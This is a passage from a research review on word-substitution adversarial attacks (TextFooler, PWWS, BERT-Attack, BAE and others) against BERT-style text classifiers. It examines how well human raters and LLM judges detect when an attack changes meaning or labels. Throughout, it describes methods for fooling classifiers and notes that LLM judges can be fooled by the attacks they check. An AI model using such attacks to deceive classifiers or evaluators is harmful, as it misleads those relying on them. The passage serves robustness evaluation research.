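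Both teams compared the judge with two people. In the table, precision is the share of pairs the judge accepted that the person also accepted, and recall is the share of pairs the person accepted that the judge also accepted. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini and person A | 0.735 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
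| GPT-4.1 Mini and person B | 0.629 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and person 1 | 0.680 | 0.815 | 0.880 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and person 2 | 0.639 | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| Person 1 and person 2 | 0.634 | | |

In a small sample of 52 pairs, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 31, including every pair that either person accepted, so all its mistakes were false acceptances. Person A rejected 23% of those 31 pairs, and person B rejected 32%. False acceptances are the worse kind of mistake for an attack because they can end up as false successes, while wrongly rejecting a rewrite only adds a little search time.

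Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for their finished attacks, but they measured it with the judge that had already approved the rewrites. Morris had warned that any attack that uses a second model to check its rewrites can end up fooling that model. The same risk applies when the second model is a language model used as a judge.

Sharma and colleagues' automatic judge made mistakes in both directions. On their 150 examples, it agreed with each of two people about as well as they agreed with each other. That is good for an automatic check, but the agreement between the two people was only moderate. The two people agreed considerably better, with a kappa of 0.79, on whether an answer departed from the document. Even careful readers evidently find it hard to decide whether two questions are equivalent, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge's accuracy.

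One published rewrite replaces a question about the best description of a tumour disease in Tasmanian devils with one asking for the biological classification of "an organism that spreads through physical contact" and causes such tumours. The model under attack answered "Transmissible cancer", which contradicts the document's description of the disease as non-infectious. But that answer is a reasonable reply to the new question, and a biologist might well say that the attack had changed what the question was about.

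Sharma and colleagues also directly compare a judge with a cosine threshold. Running the judge on every candidate would have been impractical for attacks that try thousands of them, so these attacks used cosine similarity during the search and the judge only at the end. One of them, adapted from a method called GCG, replaces words in the question with BERT's suggestions, much as a word-substitution attack does. Sharma and colleagues ran it against two small models with thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99.

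Before the judge's final check, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of the questions at every cosine-similarity threshold. The judge then rejected between 75% and 100% of those successes. The published rejection rates, 60% to 100%, are shares of all the questions attacked. Even at a threshold of 0.99, only 3 of 12 successes against one model and 2 of 10 against the other appear to have survived. The fractions imply only 12 to 15 questions per setting, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the cosine check clearly let through many changes that the judge rejected.

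Neither Liang and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tested antonyms or wrong-sense synonyms separately. Most of their attacks rephrase whole questions, so their agreement figures do not measure how often a judge would accept "urge" for "recommend". The condition that the correct answer stay the same may also make a judge lenient about small changes of meaning. In one series of rewrites from *SECA*, the "wild progenitor of maize" becomes an "ancient plant", which keeps the answer the same but drops the detail that the plant is wild.

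Both judges were small, cheap models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. GPT-5.5 chooses WordNet senses with high accuracy, which suggests that a current model could recognise most wrong-sense synonyms if asked. A direct test would be to repeat Chiang and Lee's experiment with such a model in place of the sentence encoder and with reliable sense labels.

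## How people rate the meaning of attacked text

Similarity scores are only a substitute for asking readers whether an attacked text still means the same thing. Most papers that introduce an attack also report some human judgements, but usually from very few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reviews 15 such papers. Three had no human evaluation, and of the ten with a known number of participants, eight had six or fewer.

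### What the original papers asked

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced Genetic, the attack modelled on evolution. The table compares the evaluation of Genetic with those of TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. Each evaluation used 100 attacked texts per dataset or classifier.

| Attack | Raters | What they rated | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
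| Genetic | 20 | Similarity to the original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different) | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2 | Similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0) to the original | 0.91 for film reviews, 0.86 for inference |
| PWWS | 6 | How likely it was that a machine had modified the text, from 1 to 5 | 2.08 to 2.89, against 1.70 to 2.62 for originals |
| BERT-Attack | 3 | A "semantic" score | 3.9 for film reviews, against 4.1 for originals; 3.7 for inference, against 3.9 |

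TextFooler's result is the most clearly favourable. Jin and colleagues chose two university-educated native English speakers, who first had to pass a test batch. The raters compared each attacked text with its original, and their scores were close to the maximum of 1.

The human evaluation of PWWS did not measure whether attacked texts kept their meaning, although Ren and colleagues state in their abstract that it shows the attack maintains "semantic similarity well". Workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace, saw originals and attacked texts shuffled together, classified each one, and rated how likely it was that a machine had modified it. They were never asked to compare two texts. "The food was bad" looks as natural as "The food was good", so an attack that made this swap would do very well on that rating. Ren and colleagues leave a detailed human evaluation of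 similarity to future work.

Genetic's average rating was 2.23, only just on the "similar" side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Alzantot and colleagues write that this shows a small perceived difference, which is a more favourable description than the score supports.

The scores for BERT-Attack are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not give the question they asked their judges. If the judges had rated how well each text kept the original's meaning, the originals should have received full marks, presumably 5, but they received 4.1. Perhaps the judges rated whether each text made sense by itself. If so, the scores aren't evidence of whether the meaning changed. Li and colleagues concede in their conclusion that some of BERT's candidates lose part of the meaning.

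Pairs of identical texts would have been a useful control. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) included such pairs in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, where they also asked Mechanical Turk workers about similarity. The ratings for those pairs show how far below the top score people rate unchanged text.

### Similar texts with different meanings

Morris and colleagues object to asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may call texts with different meanings similar if only a few words differ. They note that Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made "Semantic Similarity" form, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", and that attacks that replace single words benefit from it.

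TextFooler changed a reviewer's praise for a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to "pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots". Eleven of the sentence's 13 words are unchanged, so a rater could call the two versions similar, even though the attack turned a compliment into something closer to an insult.

Morris and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). Workers saw the two passages side by side with the differences highlighted. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people rated each of 100 successful attacks.

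Morris and colleagues proposed that attacked text should have an average rating of at least 4 ("Agree") to count as keeping its meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70. TextFooler was below 4 on every dataset, averaging 3.41 for IMDB reviews, 3.37 for single sentences from film reviews and 3.05 for Yelp business reviews.

These results look much worse than those in the original papers. To compare them, convert each rating to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

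converted rating = (rating − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible).

TextFooler's score for film-review sentences was 0.91 when Jin and colleagues asked about similarity, and 0.59 when Morris and colleagues asked about meaning. For Genetic, the scores were 0.59 and 0.43.

The wording probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also differed in other ways. Jin and colleagues took their film-review texts from an attack on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT. The raters were different people, and Morris and colleagues highlighted the changes. Hauser and colleagues think highlighting matters too, because people comparing two long documents will not bother to look for a few altered words. None of these teams asked the same people both questions about the same texts, so the effect of the wording alone has not been measured.

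In the survey by Morris and colleagues, an average of 5.09 of the ten raters chose the most popular answer. Ten people choosing among five answers at random would average about 3.8, so agreement was better than chance but far from strong. Morris and colleagues also included no easy test questions to identify careless workers, which they say they would add in future.

Texts from a stricter version of TextFooler averaged about 4, so a minimum of 4 seems reachable with good synonyms, even though careless answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale. The low scores for the original attacks are therefore not just a result of noisy ratings.

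Some recent papers ask a language model instead, often with similar wording. *Q-FAKER* (2025) has GPT-4o mini choose the better of two attacked texts, which doesn't show whether either is good enough. The model judges meaning preservation by whether the original and the attacked text "have similar meanings". In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o checks meaning and fluency, while the human evaluators only classify the texts.

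### Word pairs with and without a sentence

Hauser and colleagues had workers rate single word swaps, taken from attacks on BERT classifiers for AG-News and Yelp. Ratings of whole texts don't show which words changed the meaning. For each attack, workers rated 100 swaps in context, which the researchers compared with similarity scores, and another 100 word pairs with no sentence around them.

For the bare pairs, ten workers rated their agreement with the claim that replacing the first word with the second generally keeps a sentence's meaning. For the swaps in context, five workers saw the old and new versions of a text fragment one above the other, with the changed word highlighted, and rated a similar claim about the fragment. Both ratings used a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 7 ("Strongly Agree").

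| Attack | Average for words alone | Average in context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | −0.41 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | −1.13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | +0.28 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | +0.21 |

All eight averages are below 4, the neutral point. PWWS scored about as high as TextFooler without context, but its average fell by more than a point with context.

We would expect this from an attack that uses synonyms in the wrong sense. Someone who sees only "recommend" and "urge" can think of a sentence where they mean the same, such as one about a travel agent's advice, but can't choose the sense when shown "I highly urge it". Hauser and colleagues likewise explain that WordNet's synonyms are often related to the original word in a way that is wrong for the context. Chiang and Lee later found that about three quarters of PWWS's swaps were synonyms in the wrong sense.

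The two averages for PWWS come from different swaps, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall. If the ratings of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large for a seven-point scale, the difference between two averages of 100 pairs would have a standard error of

√(2²/100 + 2²/100) = 0.28.

The fall of 1.13 is four times that. The share of pairs that scored above 5 ("Somewhat Agree") also fell, from 21% to 13%, but this is weaker evidence because a difference of that size could be chance with 100 pairs in each group.

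Grammar may also have contributed. PWWS does not check the part of speech, so it can replace a verb with a noun, as when "bailiwick" replaced "study". A rater who sees only the two words will not notice the error, but it is obvious in a sentence. This explanation overlaps with the wrong-sense one, because a synonym of the noun "study" has the wrong sense when the sentence uses the verb.

The small rises for BERT-Attack and BAE are expected, since BERT chooses words that suit the sentence. But their ratings in context were still the lowest, and Hauser and colleagues conclude that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning.

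### Raters who accepted "good" for "bad"

In a first trial of Hauser and colleagues' word-pair survey, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. They seem to have judged whether both words fit into the same sentence, presumably without thinking the two were synonyms. Opposites often do fit into the same sentence, which is also why word vectors and BERT tend to confuse them.

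Hauser and colleagues then added a note to the instructions explaining that in "Today was a (good bad) day," both words fit but the meaning clearly changes. They also mixed four test pairs into each list of 100. Workers were supposed to reject "good"/"bad" and "help"/"hindrance" and accept "sofa"/"couch" and "seldom"/"rarely". Hauser and colleagues excluded workers who gave strange answers to these pairs.

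The pilot suggests that asking about meaning is not enough by itself. Many workers misread a statement that explicitly mentioned meaning, so even more might misread a question about similarity. Workers who click at random make bad swaps look better and good swaps look worse, but those who judge only whether a word fits make antonyms look better without making real synonyms look worse. Surveys without a note or test pairs to guard against this mistake may therefore have overrated attacks that use antonyms.

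That could include the survey by Morris and colleagues. In a separate study of word pairs, Morris and colleagues used almost the same statement as Hauser and colleagues, who took the idea from them. The main Morris survey was probably less vulnerable because it showed full passages and told workers to decide whether two passages "mean different things or the same".

The problem may also affect half of Hauser and colleagues' ratings. They describe the note and the test pairs only for the words shown alone. For the fragments, they mention instead rejecting anyone who rated five pairs in under a minute. If some of those workers still rated opposites as similar, the true ratings in context would be even lower.

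### From single swaps to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues used the ratings in context to estimate how many whole attacks keep the meaning. They call a swap acceptable if its average rating is at least 5, and an attack valid only if all its swaps are acceptable.

Let p be the share of acceptable swaps. If each swap is acceptable or not independently of the others, an attack with i swaps is valid with probability pⁱ. Attacks differ in length, so let q(i) be the share of attacks that have i swaps. The overall share of valid attacks is then

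P(valid) = q(1)·p + q(2)·p² + q(3)·p³ + …

For TextFooler, p is 0.24. The probability that an attack is valid is therefore 24% with one swap, 0.24² = 5.8% with two, and 0.24³ = 1.4% with three. TextFooler averages about nine swaps on news items, and at nine swaps the probability is roughly three in a million.

Using the actual mix of lengths, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid. The estimate is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. From these estimates, they claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

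Other figures in their paper allow a rough check of the published 4%. When they ran TextFooler on training texts, 26% of the successful attacks on Yelp and 11% of those on AG-News changed only one or two words. With equal numbers from both datasets, the average is 18.5%. These attacks would contribute 18.5% × 24% = 4.4% to the share of valid attacks if all had one swap, and 1.1% if all had two. Longer attacks can add at most another 1.1%. The total must therefore be between about 1% and 6%, which is consistent with the published figure.

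The check also shows that the 4% estimate depends mainly on attacks with a single swap. These must account for more than half of it, because nearly all longer attacks fail the test.

A stricter standard would lower the figures further. Only 12% of TextFooler's swaps and 6% of PWWS's scored above 6 ("Agree"). Morris and colleagues also required an answer of "Agree", on their five-point scale.

### Whether the swaps are independent

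Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that swaps in the same text are not independent, since each one affects the choice of the next, but they argue that the estimate is still more likely to overrate the attacks than to underrate them. One of their reasons is that every attack except PWWS chooses the last swap for its similarity to the original. Earlier swaps, which the attacks choose for their effect on the classifier, should therefore be worse than average.

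This is correct for long attacks, but in a single-swap attack the only swap is also the last. Suppose that last swaps are acceptable 48% of the time and earlier ones 21% of the time. With nine swaps per attack, the overall share is (0.48 + 8 × 0.21) / 9 = 0.24, which matches the ratings. But attacks with one swap would be valid 48% of the time, twice what the formula gives. Since short attacks supply most of the valid ones, the estimate could easily be too low.

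Hauser and colleagues' other reason is that people are probably less willing to accept a sentence with several changes, even if each change is acceptable alone. This is plausible because small shifts in tone can add up, but they did not test it, and the available ratings do not clearly support it. On the scale from 0 to 1, TextFooler's whole Yelp reviews scored 0.51 in the survey by Morris and colleagues, while its single swaps in context scored 0.41 in the survey by Hauser and colleagues. The surveys differ too much to settle the question, and raters of whole reviews may have overlooked some changes.

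Good swaps may also cluster in certain texts, because some texts contain more words with good synonyms than others. Clustering would make the true share of valid attacks higher. In one review printed by Alzantot and colleagues, Genetic changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot". Both swaps replace the same word with the same synonym, so anyone who accepts one will accept the other. The attack also changed "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the result is still clearly the same complaint.

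A hypothetical example shows how much clustering could matter. Suppose that 80% of the swaps are acceptable in one fifth of the texts, but only 10% in the rest. If attacks are equally long in both groups, the overall share is still 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The table compares this with the other two cases:

| Swaps in the attack | Independent, all at 24% | Last swap at 48%, earlier ones at 21% | Good swaps clustered in a fifth of the texts |
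|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 10.1% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 10.3% |

Clustering makes an attack with three swaps about seven times as likely to be valid. In the extreme case, where the swaps in each text are either all good or all bad, 24% of attacks would be valid regardless of the number of swaps.

The share of valid attacks could be higher still if good swaps were concentrated in short attacks. For example, if one attack makes two good swaps and another makes six bad ones, only a quarter of the swaps are good, but half of the attacks are valid. Bad swaps could instead be concentrated in short attacks, because a swap that reverses the meaning, such as "bad" for "good", may change the classifier's answer immediately. Ratings of isolated swaps cannot show which effect is stronger.

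Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to rate complete texts altered by nine attacks, and meaning preservation averaged only 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4. In a manual evaluation described in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), evaluators sorted attacked texts from a fact-checking dataset and found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

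The 7% is not far from the estimates by Hauser and colleagues, but BeamAttack is a severe case. It can delete words as well as replace them, which probably produced much of the nonsense, and it had the lowest score among the teams in that evaluation. Nearly all the texts also came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist such attacks. The paper suggests that the 63% may be due to BeamAttack's use of a masked language model to propose replacements.

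## Whether attacked text keeps its correct label

An attack that changes a text's meaning can still expose a real mistake if the correct label stays the same. Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues surveyed people only about meaning, so their surveys don't test this. Other researchers show people only the attacked text and ask them to classify it, the same task the victim classifier had. The labels people give help separate real mistakes from false successes.

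This method doesn't depend on what raters mean by "similar". But readers sometimes disagree with the official label even when the text is unaltered, so a survey also needs unaltered texts to estimate how many of the disagreements the attack caused.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues included that comparison. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Of the 378 adult participants, 200 came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing site, and the rest from LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. Participants read in the introduction that a program had replaced words in some texts, but not that the replacements were meant to be synonyms.

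The questionnaire had three parts:

- Each person first saw five attacked and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in mixed order. They labelled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.
- They then saw four other attacked texts, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and tried to pick them out.
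- Finally, they saw the same four texts beside their originals. They said whether the attack had added grammar errors and whether it had preserved the meaning, from 1 ("No") through 2 ("Somehow") and 3 ("Almost") to 4 ("Yes").

Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The paper's introduction emphasizes the 28.14% of attacked texts that readers put in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the original label for 11.22% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

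The share of texts whose sentiment really reversed is probably a little higher than 17%, because a reader's mistake can also restore the original label. Let f be that share, and suppose readers misjudge 11.22% of all texts, altered or not. Then

0.7186 = (1 − f) × 0.8878 + f × 0.1122,

which gives f = 0.22. The same result could also come from confusion. If the attacks had left some texts so garbled that readers could only guess, 0.5 would replace 0.1122 in the equation, and 44% of the texts would have to be that garbled.

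Comparing results across attacks helps distinguish these explanations. FGA is a faster version of Genetic, IGA is another evolutionary attack, and Kuleshov is a 2018 attack named after its first author.

| Attack | Texts given their original label | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
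| FGA | 84.2% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 3.44 | |

For the top four attacks, readers' agreement with the original label showed no statistically significant difference from their agreement on unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. They probably understood these reviews well enough but found a different opinion in them, since both attacks take their words from a masked language model, which tends to produce words that fit the sentence. Confusion is an unlikely reason because CLARE's texts were the second clearest of the nine and BAE's were about average.

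PWWS has the opposite pattern. Its texts were the least clear of any attack's, yet three quarters kept their label. We would expect this from an attack that mostly uses synonyms in the wrong sense, since these tend to make a text's verdict unclear without reversing it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that changing more words made texts less clear and lowered the ratings for meaning, but had no effect on the labels. Several odd substitutions may not change whether a review is positive or negative, though a single word can reverse a short one.

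Some features of the survey could bias these figures. The researchers sampled texts evenly across levels of alteration, up to 40% of the words, but IGA and FGA never change more than 20%, which probably helped them get the best ratings for meaning. Participants also knew that a program might have replaced words, so someone who noticed an odd word could guess what the reviewer originally wrote and label the text accordingly. This would make the attacks look better. Participants suspected alteration in 60% of the attacked texts and 21% of the unaltered ones.

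### Labels that survive a change of meaning

Readers gave texts altered by Kuleshov's attack their original label almost as often as they did for unaltered texts, but the average rating for meaning was only 2.09, just above "Somehow" on the scale. Texts altered by PWWS had the same average rating for meaning, yet readers gave them their original label 12 percentage points less often. A low rating for meaning is therefore not enough to conclude that the correct label has changed.

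Kuleshov is an exception, though. Across the nine attacks, the figures for labels and meaning correlate at 0.87, so attacks that preserve more of the meaning usually preserve more labels. Only averages can be compared, because participants judged labels and meaning on different texts.

*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested the same attacked texts for whether they kept their sentiment and whether they kept their meaning. Its attack, PLAT, replaces whole phrases rather than single words. Sixty volunteers judged 100 attacked Yelp reviews from each of three attacks, with six answers per review. PLAT kept the sentiment in 77.1% of cases but the meaning in only 39.8%. For CLARE, another of the attacks, the figures were 49.8% and 33.3%.

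PLAT's better result for labels probably comes from a filter that checks sentiment and ignores the rest of the meaning. The researchers trained a language model to estimate how probable a phrase is in texts of each class. For a new phrase, they calculated

R = probability in the original class / highest probability in any other class,

and rejected the phrase if R was below 1. In one review, PLAT changed "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". That is still praise, but the attack has made up a name for the restaurant.

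CLARE changed the same words to "I hate this place". The reviewer then praises the burgers and the owner, so many readers would still call the review positive as a whole. Lei and colleagues asked whether any change flipped the sentiment of the part it replaced, and by that standard the review did not keep its correct label. Their figures may therefore be lower than if volunteers had classified whole reviews, although 49.8% for CLARE is close to the 55.4% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found.

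### Sentiment, abuse and news topics

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million successful attacks to help programs recognise which attack method had altered a text. It used twelve methods, some of which change letters rather than words. Mechanical Turk workers rated 5,581 of the attacked texts for sentiment or toxicity from 1 to 5, with five workers per text. A label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the correct side of 3, or exactly 3 for a neutral text.

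By this rule, 67.6% of the labels survived. The rates for individual attacks ranged from 61.1% to 73.9%, but the task made a much bigger difference:

| Task | Texts | Labels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Tweets about climate change | 48.3% |
| Sentiment | SST-2 film reviews | 50.7% |
| Sentiment | IMDB film reviews | 52.4% |
| Abuse | Hatebase tweets | 80.7% |
| Abuse | Wikipedia discussion pages | 81.2% |
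| Abuse | Civil Comments (news sites) | 81.3% |

Abusive comments often contain several insults, so changing one word rarely makes them polite. One Wikipedia comment calls its target a "moron" and then mentions "fools" and people with "no brains". TextFooler changed "moron" to "cretin", and the classifier then wrongly labeled the comment non-toxic, though it would be abusive even without that word. However, the researchers attacked only toxic comments, so workers who were quick to call things toxic would also have raised the rates at which attacked comments kept their correct label.

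In a short review, one word can determine the sentiment. The IGA attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. This counted as a successful attack, even though positive is the correct label for the new sentence.

Another review shows how different the recorded successes can be. The reviewer was "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole", and every attack below made the classifier call the review positive:

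- BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", so the classifier had good reason to change its answer.
- FGA changed it to "displeased", along with two less important words. The review is still a complaint, but the classifier was 96.2% confident that it was positive.
- TextFooler changed it to "incensed", and also turned "the movie winds up" into "the movie gusty up", as if "winds" meant moving air. The sentence is garbled, but nobody would mistake it for praise.

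The low rates for sentiment do not mean that half of the reviews switched between positive and negative, because Asthana and colleagues report no ratings of the unaltered texts, and a median of exactly 3 counts as a lost label for a positive or negative review. Attacks that only introduce typos give a rough baseline. One of them changed "amateurish" to "amateirish", which should not affect how people rate the review, yet only 61% of this attack's SST-2 texts kept their label.

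The figure was 62% for IGA, no lower than the baseline. It was 43% for TextFooler, 18 points below the baseline, and 31% for BAE, 30 points below. Each figure comes from about 90 texts, so differences of less than about 15 points could be due to chance.

The studies agree fairly well about BAE on short reviews, but not about TextFooler. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts kept their label, and in the experiment by Mozes and colleagues, 93% of its successful texts kept their sentiment. In *TCAB*, the figures were only 43% for SST-2 and 41% for IMDB. *TCAB*'s scoring rule probably explains much of the gap, since typos also made many texts lose their label under that rule.

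The length of the text may also matter. Mozes and colleagues found that 82% of the texts from BAE's successful attacks on IMDB reviews kept their sentiment. Reviewers usually give their verdict more than once in a long review, so reversing a single word has less effect on the overall sentiment.

There is less evidence about topic labels. *LBA* used GPT-4o instead of people for part of its evaluation. The model gave the original label to 61–66% of attacked film reviews, depending on the attack, and to 91.5% of unaltered reviews. For news items, the figure was 76–82% for three of the attacks and 89.4% for unaltered items. The smaller drop for news fits the argument that a story's facts can change without changing its topic. But GPT-4o is itself a classifier, so some of its disagreements with the original labels may be mistakes that the attacks caused.

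### Discarding nine examples in ten

People can also check a test set's labels before using it. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by running 14 attack methods on five tasks: sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate questions, and three versions of natural language inference. The methods include typos and rewritten sentences as well as word substitution.

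The AdvGLUE researchers first filtered their adversarial examples automatically. They kept an example made to fool one model only if it also fooled two others, and word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words. Human annotators who had passed a training step, described on AdvGLUE's website, then labelled the examples. Only about 10% of the generated examples received at least four out of five votes for the original label. The researchers conclude that the other 90% or so either changed the meaning or misled people too.

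Some of the discarded 90% may have kept their original label, because the rule discards an example even when three of its five annotators chose that label. But the strict rule can't fully explain why the result is lower than the 71.86% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found. Even if every discarded example had three votes for the original label, that label would have received at most 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64% of all votes.

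Requiring each example to fool three models may have increased the share of false successes, where the attack changes the correct label. If an attack turns a positive review into a negative one, every good classifier will change its answer, so the example easily passes this filter. The filter also tends to keep errors that several models share, but it is less likely to keep a mistake caused by a quirk of one model.

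Removing texts with doubtful labels shrank the test set, but the remaining examples are still difficult for classifiers. ELECTRA Large, a language model that the researchers had not used to generate the attacks, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary versions of these tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

### An attack that hardly affected readers

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a later attack by the same two lead researchers, did much better with people. It combines typos, WordNet synonyms and words with similar BERT vectors. A word's BERT vector depends on the sentence, so its nearest neighbours can differ by sense. The candidates for "experienced" include "encountered" and "saw" in "what I've experienced here", but "skilled" and "trained" in "experienced sales rep". SemAttack has about 12 candidates per word on average, compared with 48 for BERT-Attack. Wang, Xu and colleagues say BERT-Attack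 sometimes replaces words with their antonyms.

Annotators read 50 attacked and 50 unaltered Yelp reviews and chose between the true star rating and the wrong one the attack was meant to produce. They chose correctly for 93.9% of the attacked reviews and 95.6% of the unaltered ones. The BERT classifier got all the attacked reviews wrong. In a similar test on Chinese news items, annotators chose correctly for 93.7% of the attacked items and 94.0% of the unaltered ones.

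The difference for Yelp is less than one review in 50. With so few texts, the true drop could be up to about 10 points, but a drop like the 33 points for BAE in the larger survey is very unlikely.

The test was also fairly easy because the wrong answer was usually the opposite extreme, such as five stars for a one-star review. If the attack had softened a furious review into a lukewarm one, annotators would probably still have chosen one star over five. The attack altered about 10% of the words on average, and some of the changes were only typos. Even so, the result is good evidence that an attack can fool a classifier without changing how readers judge the review.

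### Tasks that depend on the full meaning

For some tasks, almost any change of meaning also changes the correct answer. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, by Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), describes attacks on programs that score machine translations. Because these programs give a number rather than a class, the researchers divided the scores into three bands. They used BERT-Attack, TextFooler and a stricter version of TextFooler to push good translations from the top band to the bottom one.

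Three of the researchers judged whether the altered translations from 240 successful attacks were as adequate as before, worse or much worse. On average, they judged only about 9% to be as adequate as before. The others deserved lower scores, though perhaps not as low as the scoring program gave them. The acceptable changes included replacing "huge" with "massive" and "says" with "states". One of the worst changed "several hours a day" to "several calendar a dag".

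To explain the low figure, Leiter and colleagues give the example of changing "Bill is rich" to "Tom is rich", which keeps the sentiment but makes the sentence a wrong translation. In translation, preserving the label means preserving the meaning, and the figure is close to the low estimates from surveys about meaning.

The 9% is only a rough estimate because the researchers sampled from the most and least similar tenths of the altered texts and did not agree on guidelines beforehand. They still agreed reasonably well on whether a translation had become worse at all, with a kappa of about 0.64.

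Fact-checking also depends on detail. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that human judges found that only 11% of the attacked texts kept their original meaning. In a smaller set the team examined, about half the texts contained new false information, such as "professional maid" for "professional athlete". About a quarter of the changes negated the original, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". This change makes a false claim true, so a fact-checking program that changes its verdict is correct.

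### Which swaps change the label

These surveys count lost labels but don't record which kind of swap caused each loss. An attacked review often contains several new words, but a reader gives it only one label. The 14-point drop for PWWS compared with unaltered texts could come from wrong-sense synonyms, replaced names or a few especially bad swaps.

Antonyms listed in WordNet are probably too rare to explain most of the losses. Chiang and Lee found that they made up only 0.3% of BAE's swaps in news items. Even if the rate were ten times as high in reviews and each review had five swaps, only about 14% of the reviews would contain a listed antonym. The calculation used above for all nine attacks implies that BAE reversed about 43% of its reviews.

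Many of the other reversals probably come from replacements that conflict with the original word in context but aren't its dictionary opposite, such as "enthusiastic" for "amateurish". In one example from *TCAB*, BAE changed "never" to "still" in "it never manages to put them on the same path", which turns a criticism of a film into a compliment.

This estimate has to combine news and reviews because most of the human labels are for the sentiment of reviews, while Chiang and Lee counted swap types mainly in news-topic data.

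A more direct test would be to sort the swaps in attacked reviews by type, restore the original words one at a time, and ask new readers to label the review after each change. If restoring "dissatisfied" were enough to make a review negative again, "satisfied" must have been the word that changed its label.

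## Attack success and training when bad swaps are restricted

Surveys show how many attacked texts are invalid, but not how often an attack would succeed without its bad swaps. To measure this, researchers have rerun existing attacks under stricter rules.

### Higher thresholds and a grammar checker

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but made its checks stricter. Their version, TextFooler-Adjusted, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the original word and its replacement, up from 0.5, and a similarity of at least 0.98 between the old and new texts. It also rejects any swap that adds an error detected by LanguageTool, a grammar checker with thousands of hand-written rules.

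The researchers used workers' ratings to choose these thresholds. They set the word threshold at 0.9 after workers rated pairs of words. They then ran the attack with sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. They chose 0.98 because workers on average agreed (a rating of about 4) that the texts produced at that threshold kept their meaning.

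The sentence scores come from a version of BERT trained to judge the similarity of sentence pairs, but Chiang and Lee list the Universal Sentence Encoder instead. The difference matters because a score of 0.98 does not set the same standard with every encoder.

Average ratings, previously between 3.05 and 3.41, rose to 4.06 for IMDB reviews, 3.94 for Yelp reviews and 4.18 for single sentences from film reviews. People also found the attacked film-review sentences harder to tell from real ones, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler's texts and 50% by chance.

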